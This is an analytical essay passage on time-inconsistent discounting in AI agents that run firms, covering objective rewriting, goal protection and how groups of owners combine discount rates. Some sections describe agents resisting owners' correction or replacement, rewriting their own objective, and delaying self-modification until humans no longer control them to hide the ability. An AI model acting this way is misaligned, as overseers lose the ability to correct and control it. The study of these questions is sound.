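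This also means the agent would stop restarting the curve but has no reason to give up the curve itself. If the quasi-hyperbolic agent made itself exponential in the current quarter, it would have to start the rewiring now, which it values at 18 less than starting next quarter, and pass up a loan that it values at 293. If the hyperbolic agent did the same, it would have to accept the upgrade in quarter 0, which it values at −11.4. It is misleading to say that such an agent would "remove its hyperbolic discounting", because the hyperbolic agent's frozen weights still form a hyperbola.

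Miller and Yampolskiy offer six reasons why an agent might not rewrite its objective, or not at first. The simplest is that it may be unable to, perhaps because its creators blocked such changes. Omohundro doubts that these barriers would hold against a very capable system, since it would treat them as problems to solve. Whether a less capable agent can make the change depends largely on where its discounting comes from. It can change the weights in a planning formula it has permission to edit, but this may have little effect if its impatience comes from training.

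The agent may also not want to change its objective, either because it dislikes such changes in themselves or because its goals conflict. Miller and Yampolskiy compare it to someone who most wants to marry a very charitable person but dislikes how such people put strangers before their families. That person might be able to remove the dislike but decide that doing so would change too much of who they are. The comparison applies less to an agent whose only goal is to maximize a weighted sum of profits, because it has no second goal that the rewrite could damage.

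An agent that can easily bind its later selves by contract or other means does not need to rewrite its objective. But a firm makes many decisions, and a contract for each would be expensive, so this reason against rewriting weakens as the number of decisions grows.

Two of the reasons would only postpone the rewrite. The agent might wait until humans no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can change its objective. If so, an agent that had not rewritten its objective might still be able to and want to. The agent might also wait because the rewrite takes time. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an agent racing to collect resources in an expanding universe, where spending even a few nanoseconds on the rewrite would put some resources permanently out of reach. In a firm, the equivalent might be taking the agent offline for the change during its busiest week.

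The last reason is that the formula needs a count of elapsed time, and relativity makes clocks run at different speeds for an agent that travels very fast or passes near a black hole. The agent might even travel so as to change its own count. Firms have a more ordinary version of this problem. Suppose a hyperbolic agent counts only the quarters when it is running, and its operator switches it off from quarter 10 to quarter 30. When it restarts, $m$ is 10 instead of 30, so its discount rate is 7.1% instead of 2.9%, and it would cancel a planned project that returned 5% over one quarter. An agent that used the calendar date would avoid this.

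None of these reasons makes the rewrite unlikely for an agent that understands its own reversals, expects to face many decisions and can change its objective with little effort. The case for expecting a rewrite is much weaker if the agent lacks any one of these features.

### Protecting a goal by changing the code

The rewrite seems to conflict with another of Omohundro's arguments, that agents will protect their goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains the reasoning with an agent that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. Because the agent still wants paperclips when it decides, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping the old goal will usually lead to more.

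When discounting is re-applied each quarter, leaving the code unchanged does not preserve the goal. The quasi-hyperbolic agent's code favours profit in the current quarter, so it favours quarter 0 in quarter 0 and quarter 1 in quarter 1. To keep pursuing its quarter-0 ranking of outcomes, the agent has to change the code. Omohundro's argument therefore supports the rewrite if "goal" means the ranking of outcomes rather than the text of the program.

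Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that agents protect their goals. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored objective, or it might delete part of an objective that takes up too much storage. It might also add a desire for revenge to its objective and show this to an enemy as a deterrent. Miller and Yampolskiy generalise from this third case by treating the agent's later selves as the other parties. But the deterrent works only if the enemy believes in it, while rewriting the objective to stop reversals needs no such belief because it changes what the later self wants.

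*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formally studies when an agent would want to modify itself. It compares three ways an agent could value its future.

| Type of agent | Judges future outcomes by | Expects future actions to follow | Attitude to modifying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future objective | Its present or its future policy | Seeks it |
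| Ignorant | Its present objective | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present objective | Its future policy | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent does best by giving itself an objective that scores every outcome as perfect. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its objective with one that always returns the maximum score, after which it has no reason to win games. The ignorant agent does not account for how a modification will change its later actions, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that a modified version would play worse chess, so it declines the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original objective in the situations it actually reaches.

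Their proof assumes a single exponential discount factor, so it does not cover an agent that re-applies a hyperbolic discount curve. If that agent values the future in the same way, judging by its present weights and correctly predicting what its unchanged code will do, it does the opposite and rewrites the code. It does this because the unchanged code would cancel plans it wants to keep. The ignorant agent closely resembles the naive discounter because it expects to follow its present plan whatever happens to its code, so a rewrite appears to make no difference.

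After the rewrite, the agent has reason to resist another change to its objective, even though it sought the first, because its ranking of policies is now fixed. The quasi-hyperbolic agent discounts exponentially from quarter 1 on, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to it directly. The argument should carry over to an agent with the frozen hyperbola, at least with a finite planning horizon, because that agent also judges every later policy by one fixed set of weights.

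Suppose 100 quarters after the rewrite, the owners want to reset the hyperbolic agent to exponential discounting at 2%. The reset agent would reject the project that costs 100 and returns 125 after 20 quarters. The present agent values that project at +4.8, so to protect this project alone, it would give up as much as 4.8 of current profit to block the reset. Everitt and colleagues list such resistance among the drawbacks of realistic agents, because if the designers specified the first objective badly, the agent will oppose their attempts to correct it.

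*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later paper on Omohundro's site, notes that a system may accept a change to its goals rather than resist it if it expects the alternative to be worse. The paper's example is a very poor system that takes payment for adopting a marketer's aims. If the owners can replace the hyperbolic agent with an exponential one, refusing the reset gains the agent nothing unless it can also prevent or delay its replacement.

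An agent can also freeze the wrong weights. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that Everitt and colleagues' harmlessness result fails for agents that are not perfectly rational. Suppose the hyperbolic agent mistakenly enters $\kappa$ as 0.025 instead of 0.25. Its discount rate starts at 2.5% and falls below the market rate after 10 quarters instead of 46. Its later selves judge by the mistaken weights, so they have no reason to correct the error. Omohundro expects capable systems to examine themselves closely before making any such change, because a small error in a goal affects everything that follows.

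### Choosing the weights at the start

Owners can avoid plan reversals by giving the agent time-consistent discount weights before it starts work. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an agent's objective to do this, though they claim only that it would "somewhat simplify the alignment problem". An agent that starts with these weights has no need to prevent reversals by signing rigid contracts, misleading its later selves or editing its objective.

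Calendar-dated weights of any shape would stop the reversals, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds its agents with them. But weights that are not exponential depend on a clock that must keep counting through every change of software. If the operator installs a new model in quarter 40 and its count starts from zero, a hyperbolic agent's discount rate goes from 2.3% back to 25%. The new model will then cancel plans its predecessor made, even though each model is consistent on its own.

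Exponential weights avoid this weakness, because a copy that starts late, loses count or spends a year switched off still ranks the remaining plans the same way. The exponential curve is the only one with this property, and the only one an agent can re-apply without reversals. A firm that expects to replace its models often therefore has a practical reason to prefer exponential discounting, whatever its view of which curve is right.

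Consistent weights can still be wrong for the owners. If the owners' cost of capital rises to 4% a quarter, an agent with $\delta = 0.98$ would still pay 100 for a return of 107 two quarters later. The agent puts the net present value of that investment at +2.8, but for the owners it is now −1.1. The agent may resist having its discount factor corrected. Leaving it time-inconsistent would not make it safer, since a sophisticated agent would want to freeze its weights and would then resist correction too. The owners therefore need to keep control of the objective whichever discount curve they choose.

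If the owners discover that an agent already in use is quasi-hyperbolic, they can time the correction so that it has no reason to object. Switching it to exponential discounting immediately would remove the extra weight it gives to the current quarter's profit. If they announce in quarter 0 that the switch will take effect in quarter 1, the agent keeps that weight through quarter 0, and the change is the one it would have chosen itself.

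The hyperbolic agent might not agree to the change even with notice. In quarter 0 it would gain 3.8 from a switch to exponential discounting with $\delta = 0.98$ next quarter, because the firm would then wait for the better licence sale. But it would lose 11.4 if the firm also went ahead with the upgrade in quarter 1. Whether the agent favours the switch therefore depends on the firm's upcoming projects, and the owners may have to impose it.

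## Whether hyperbolic discounting matches what stakeholders want

Owners who control an agent's objective still have to choose a discount curve. A common argument for a hyperbolic curve is that it matches human intuitions about time. This could mean that people choose as if they discounted hyperbolically, that they approve of choosing that way when they think it over, or that a hyperbolic curve fairly combines the wishes of several owners who disagree about how much to discount. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

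### How people choose and what they endorse

Experiments find present bias, although the result depends on what people are choosing. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, had 425 community health workers in Pakistan divide household visits between two days, a week apart. The workers chose first a week before the earlier day, then again on that day. In the second choice, they assigned about 9% fewer visits to the earlier day than they had in the first. Pairs deciding jointly cut the number by 13%, and their bias came mostly from the more present-biased member.

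The evidence for present bias is weaker for money. Chaudhry and Hussain cite studies in which inconsistent choices between payments almost vanished on average once the experimenters made payment reliable and controlled for transaction costs. At least half of Halevy's subjects made time-consistent choices. Dividends are money, so an owner who puts off unpleasant work may have no present bias about dividends.

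Some people accept deadlines or locked savings accounts that limit their later choices. This suggests that they don't endorse their reversals, since someone who approved of changing the plan would have no reason to prevent it. Laibson observed that people rarely choose pure commitments outside experiments, but this doesn't show that they endorse their reversals, since they may not foresee them or may want to stay flexible.

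A commitment reflects only what the earlier self wanted, and the later self would often prefer to be released from it. Owners can settle this conflict for their firm by deciding which of their own judgements the agent should follow, such as those they make when approving the annual budget.

There seems to be no published survey of which discount curve shareholders, employees or customers want a company's AI agent to use. A useful survey would describe the equipment upgrade and ask whether the firm should schedule it, and whether the agent should be free to cancel it when the 100 falls due if nothing has changed. Someone who endorsed a declining discount rate might still answer no to the second question, because a declining rate causes reversals only if the agent restarts the discount schedule when it reconsiders the plan. Employees and customers might also care more about jobs or products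 than about when profit arrives, and no discount curve for profit would represent those concerns.

### Two owners with different rates

Suppose two owners discount exponentially, one at 2% a year and the other at 20%, and the agent gives them equal weight. Its weight on profit $t$ years away is

$$W(t) = \tfrac12\left(1.02^{-t} + 1.2^{-t}\right)$$

This implies a discount rate of 10.3% for the first year and 2.7% for the twentieth. As in the earlier average of two exponential curves, the rate falls because the impatient owner gives almost no weight to distant profit.

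The firm can receive 100 in year 10 or 107 in year 11. In year 0 the agent values these at 49.1 and 50.2, so it plans to wait. If it resets the two owners' weights to equal every year, it switches to preferring the 100 in year 6, and in year 10 it takes the 100 because it values the 107 at only 97.0. The agent's plan reverses even though the patient owner has preferred the 107 throughout and the impatient owner the 100.

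Such a reversal can leave both owners worse off. Suppose the firm has to pay 1 in year 0 for the right to take the later payment. The agent buys the right because it values waiting at 1.1 more than taking the 100. It then doesn't use the right, and both owners would have preferred not to buy it.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a more extreme example. An agent chooses between work and play in every period. One objective gives a reward of 0.5 for each period of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives 0.3 for each period of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these values.

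| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays once, intending to work from then on, but in the next period it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up with the worst of the four plans.

"Equal weight" is also ambiguous. The patient owner values a steady profit of 1 a year at 51 and the impatient owner values it at 6, so adding their totals favours the patient one. If the agent first rescales the totals so that both owners value that steady profit equally, the group's first-year discount rate rises from 10.3% to 17.8%. The agent then prefers the 100 from the start, so its plan doesn't reverse. The owners would have to agree on a scale before they could call either result fair.

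### Why a single compromise rate fails

If the owners try to avoid reversals by having the agent discount at a rate between theirs, such as 10% a year, the agent can reject a plan that both owners want. Suppose a plan adds 15 to profit now, costs 85 in year 10 and adds 100 in year 20.

| Discount rate | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| 2% (patient owner) | +12.6 |
| 20% (impatient owner) | +3.9 |
| 10% (compromise) | −2.9 |

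The impatient owner likes the 15 now and cares little about the rest, while the patient owner likes the total gain of 30. The compromise rate gives substantial weight to the cost in year 10 but much less to the profit in year 20.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a working paper published in a journal in 2015, prove that every intermediate rate has this problem. In their model, all members of a group experience the same stream of outcomes. Each member discounts exponentially and has an increasing, twice continuously differentiable utility function for the outcome in each period. A collective utility function ranks the possible streams, and they impose three conditions on it:

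- It is unanimous, so if every member prefers one stream to another, it does too.
- It is twice continuously differentiable.
- It is "time consistent", which for them means that moving two streams later by the same amount never changes their ranking, and neither does changing what happens in periods where they are identical.

Any function that meets these conditions must use one member's discount factor. If members who share a discount factor also share a utility function, apart from scaling and a constant, any such function must follow one member's preferences entirely. Jackson and Yariv call this dictatorial. The theorem requires more than two periods, and they use three to rule out an intermediate discount factor, as in the example above.

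A vote would not settle the matter either. The table shows three owners choosing between plans that pay profit over three years.

| Plan | Profit in years 1, 2 and 3 | Owner who counts only year 1 | Owner who halves the weight each year | Owner who does not discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17.0 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces cycles whenever a group has at least three members, they share the same utility function, no majority has the same discount factor, and nothing restricts the available streams. In such a cycle, one majority prefers stream B to stream A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C. If an agent put each decision to a shareholder vote, whoever chose the order of the votes could therefore move it from A to B to C and back to A.

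### Keeping the original weights

The theorem's definition of time consistency is stricter than the one used so far. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that the definition combines stationarity (moving both streams equally far into the future doesn't change their ranking) with time invariance (the group uses the same ranking every day). A group that gives weight to members with different discount rates can't have stationary preferences, but it can still keep to its plans if it gives up time invariance.

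To do this, the group has to change how much weight each member gets as time passes. If member $i$ has a discount factor $\beta_i$ and starts with weight $w_i$, the weight after $\tau$ years must be

$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i\,\beta_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\,\beta_j^{\tau}}$$

Millner and Heal prove that the only weights that make a weighted sum time-consistent are the original weights attached to calendar dates, rescaled each year to add up to 1. Here $\beta_i$ is an ordinary discount factor, unrelated to present bias. The two owners' shares change as follows.

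| Year | Patient owner's share of the weight | Group's discount rate for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 84% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 96% | 2.6% |

In year 10 the agent values the 107 at 102.3 and waits for it, as planned. But by year 20 the impatient owner has almost no influence on its choices, which may look unfair to someone who still owns half the firm.

Millner and Heal defend the shift with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. If the planner returned ten years later and ignored the past, it would give Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their shares equal again. Millner and Heal believe most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already benefited from her money. By the same reasoning, the agent already favoured the impatient owner when it traded early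 profit against later profit, and restarting the weights would favour that owner again.

Millner and Heal's other story is about a country that discovers oil. Each generation decides how much to extract, and people in every generation disagree about how much to leave for later ones. The people alive in a given year were not part of earlier decisions, so they will probably weigh their own opinions afresh. Millner and Heal describe this as what groups do, without defending it.

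Partners who stay in a firm for decades resemble the twins, but a listed company is closer to the oil case because its shareholders change. Suppose the impatient owner sells in year 10 to someone who also discounts at 20%. The buyer owns half the shares, but the agent gives them only 16% of the weight, and they did not benefit from the firm's earlier decisions. But unlike a future citizen, the buyer chose to join. If the firm publishes the agent's weights, the buyer can consider them when deciding what to pay.

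Pitis reaches a similar result for AI agents that serve several people or objectives. If the agent is to be consistent, serve objectives with different discount factors and be indifferent whenever every objective is, its reward must depend on the past as well as the current situation and action. Pitis solves this by storing one extra number for each objective. When the discount rates are constant, as they are for the two owners, a reliable calendar is enough. Pitis also proposes "historical discounting", which gives up some consistency for fairness between generations.

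### What people do when they choose for a group

The closest evidence on what people consider a fair combination of discount factors is an experiment in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), where subjects acted as planners for other people with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the planners showed present bias and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

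In the working paper's experiment, tokens of three colours stood for three periods, and each group member exchanged them for cash at rates that matched an assigned discount factor. For example, a member with a factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a token of the first colour, 0.9 cents for the second and 0.81 cents for the third. Nobody had to wait, so the planners' own impatience could not affect the results, and the present bias came from how they combined other people's interests.

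Millner and Heal object that each planner made only one-off choices. A planner might choose 105 tokens of the first colour over 160 of the second, yet choose 160 of the third over 105 of the second. This violates stationarity but does not show that the planner would abandon a plan when the later period arrived. The experiment therefore supports a declining discount rate for groups, but does not establish whether people would want an agent to restart the decline each period.

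Only about a third of the planners acted as if they were just adding up the members' payoffs. The rest also tried to limit inequality among the payoffs. A weighted sum of the owners' valuations ignores that inequality, so even an agent that combined their discount curves correctly might not divide gains and losses as most people would.

### When the owners can divide the money differently

The two-owner example assumes both owners value the same stream of profit. In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) instead let the group decide how to divide each period's income among its members. An efficient group gives its impatient members larger shares early and its patient members larger shares later.

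The group's discount rate is then a weighted average of the members' rates:

$$r_{\text{group}}(t) = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,T_i(t)}{\sum_i T_i(t)}$$

Here $r_i$ is member $i$'s rate and $T_i$ is that member's tolerance for changes in consumption. A member who insists on steady consumption has a $T_i$ near zero and hardly affects the group's rate, because the other members absorb any change in income. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that when every member's rate is constant, the group's rate falls over time if people become more tolerant as they consume more, and rises if they become less tolerant.

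In one example, the members discount at 5% and 20% a year, and both are very tolerant of changes in their consumption. The impatient member consumes nearly everything at first, and the patient one nearly everything later. The group's discount rate falls from about 20% to about 5%, mostly around year nine. In another example, the patient member is also the more tolerant one. The group's discount rate is then lower when its income is higher, so no fixed discount curve could represent the group.

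Their result describes a plan made at the start. If the group restarted the process in year 15, the impatient member would ask for most of the income again, as Ada might. Ordinary shares don't separate early dividends from later ones, so a firm that wanted to follow the efficient plan would have to issue different kinds of claims, such as one that pays large dividends early and another that pays later.

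### When the firm's survival is uncertain

An unknown risk of closure can also produce a hyperbolic curve, as Sozou's 1998 argument showed, but the curve changes as the firm survives. Let $\lambda$ be the firm's constant closure rate per quarter. The agent doesn't know $\lambda$ and gives its possible values a probability density proportional to $e^{-\lambda/\kappa}$, which has mean $\kappa$. If the firm survives for $T$ quarters, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by the probability of surviving that long:

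$$e^{-\lambda/\kappa} \times e^{-\lambda T} = e^{-\lambda(1+\kappa T)/\kappa}$$

The new density has the same form as the old one, with $\kappa$ replaced by

$$\kappa_T = \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa T}$$

Discounting with $\kappa_T$ gives the calendar-dated hyperbola described earlier, so an agent that updates correctly makes no plan reversals.

With $\kappa$ at 0.25, the updated figure is 0.125 after a year, 0.083 after two years and 0.023 after ten. Suppose the firm will lose its licence if it closes. In quarter 8 the updating agent values the later sale for 130 at 111, so it waits as planned. An agent that restarts the curve at 0.25 ignores the two years of survival, values the sale at 87 and takes the 100.

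If the firm launches a product in quarter 20, the product's own chance of failure is a new unknown risk, and the agent can start a new discount curve for that product's profits. It should still use the older, flatter curve for the risk that the firm itself will close.

A $\kappa$ of 0.25 also implies a 50% chance of closing within a year, which is far too high for most established firms. If the agent's profit forecasts already allow for closure, discounting for it counts the risk twice.

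Suppose a single owner thinks that 2% and 20% a year are equally likely to be the correct discount rate. The average weights are the same as for the two owners. Ebert and colleagues treat both cases with the same class of discount functions, so their result on delayed investment applies to both. A firm's survival for ten years is evidence that its closure risk is low, but the passage of ten years isn't evidence that 2% is the correct rate. The owner's beliefs therefore stay at 50–50, and the owner still has to decide whether the agent should keep its original weights or restart them.

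### Governments that use declining rates

Governments have faced this choice in appraising public projects whose effects last for generations. Economists disagree widely about the correct rate. Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, report a 2001 survey by Weitzman in which economists gave an average of 3.96% a year for long-term projects, with a standard deviation of 2.94%. If their answers follow a gamma distribution, a standard skewed curve for positive quantities, the average of their exponential weights has a discount rate of

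$$r(t) = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma^2 t/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The rate falls from 4.0% today to 1.9% after 50 years and 1.2% after 100.

Since 2003, the UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, has set lower discount rates for the distant future. In the 2022 edition, the rate is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 3% for years 31 to 75, then falls in steps to 1% after 300 years. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in 2023 that allowed declining rates for long-term effects, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to withdraw that guidance and restore the 2003 version, whose standard rates are a constant 3% and 7%.

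The British schedule can cause reversals if officials restart it at every appraisal. Suppose a project costs 100 in year 31 and brings its benefits in year 75. To pass today, the benefits must be worth at least 367. If officials wait until year 31 and restart the schedule, the higher rate applies to the project's first 30 years, so the benefits must be worth at least 425. A project with benefits worth 400 would pass today and fail in year 31.

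Officials could prevent this by attaching the lower rates to calendar years, so that the rate for 2070 would be the same whenever they appraised the project. As in the oil story, the argument against this is that it binds later citizens to the weights of people who may no longer be alive. Restarting the schedule at each appraisal treats each generation's views equally, but today's government then can't rely on its successors to finish what it plans. If the rate declines because future economic growth is uncertain, later officials should replace the schedule with one based on what they have learned. That change of mind is justified, whereas restarting the old schedule would ignore the new information.

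These schedules only weakly support using hyperbolic discounting in a firm. The British rate is constant for 30 years, longer than most firms plan, and then falls by half a percentage point. The hyperbolic agent's rate starts at 25% a quarter and halves within a year.

### The best case for a hyperbolic scheme

The case for hyperbolic discounting is strongest for a private firm or cooperative whose members have different discount rates, expect to stay for many years, and can't easily sell their shares or borrow against them. They might reasonably refuse to let one member's rate decide for the group. Jackson and Yariv prove that if such a group uses a fixed list of discount weights and respects unanimity, the list must be a weighted sum of the members' own discount curves. The result assumes that all members share a utility function with no upper or lower limit, which is reasonable if they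 value profits and losses in proportion to their size. Unless one rate gets all the weight, the group's discount rate must decline as the delay grows. *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, an earlier version of Gollier and Zeckhauser's paper, concludes that such groups should not discount exponentially even if all their members do.

A declining rate also gives patient members more influence over distant profit than a simple average of the rates would. For the two owners, the average rate of 11% would give profit in year 20 a weight of 0.12, while their combined curve gives it 0.35. More generally, Wei finds that more diverse groups discount less heavily.

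This argument favours calendar-dated weights. The best argument for restarting them is that the owners themselves change. Suppose that in every quarter, 30% of the weight belongs to owners who want profit only in that quarter, and 70% to owners who discount exponentially with $\delta = 0.98$. The combined weight is 1 for the current quarter and

$$0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.98^t = 0.7 \times 0.98^t$$

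for every later one. This is exactly the quasi-hyperbolic agent with $\beta = 0.7$. If the short-term owners leave each quarter and new ones replace them, the agent has to restart its curve to keep giving them 30%. It would cancel the equipment upgrade in quarter 1 because the owners who had just arrived did not want to pay for it.

### The best case against it

Those short-term owners would probably not want the agent to cancel the upgrade if they could sell their shares. Cancelling saves the firm 100 in quarter 1, but at a market rate of 2% a quarter the lost return is worth 115. If buyers know about the project, an owner who sells at the end of the quarter loses more on the share price than they gain in profit. Owners need to consider only this quarter's profit if they can't sell their shares or if buyers can't see what the firm has given up.

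The same reasoning can settle the dispute between the 2% and 20% owners. Suppose both can borrow and lend at 5% a year. In year 10, the impatient owner can borrow 101.9 against the 107 due a year later, which is better than taking 100. Both owners now want the firm to wait and to choose the plan with the highest value at 5%, because they can save or spend the proceeds as they like. The agent can discount exponentially at the market rate for both owners without knowing how patient either of them is.

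Even where owners can't trade, few groups would justify the hyperbola used here. With $\kappa$ at 0.25, it is the average discount curve of owners whose yearly discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of those owners would discount at more than 100% a year, and a quarter at more than 300%. If the factors were instead spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the group's discount rate would be 11% for the first year and 4.8% for the twentieth. A designer who wants to represent actual owners would do better to ask for their rates and average the resulting curves than to start from a hyperbola.

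None of this justifies restarting the discount curve for a stable group of owners. Restarting it can leave every owner worse off, as when the firm buys the right to a later payment and then takes the earlier one. If the owners have agreed on how much weight each of them gets, they can have the agent fix the combined discount weights by calendar date. If someone joins or leaves and they want to change the weights, they can do so openly at a review, instead of having the agent do it automatically whenever a cost falls due.
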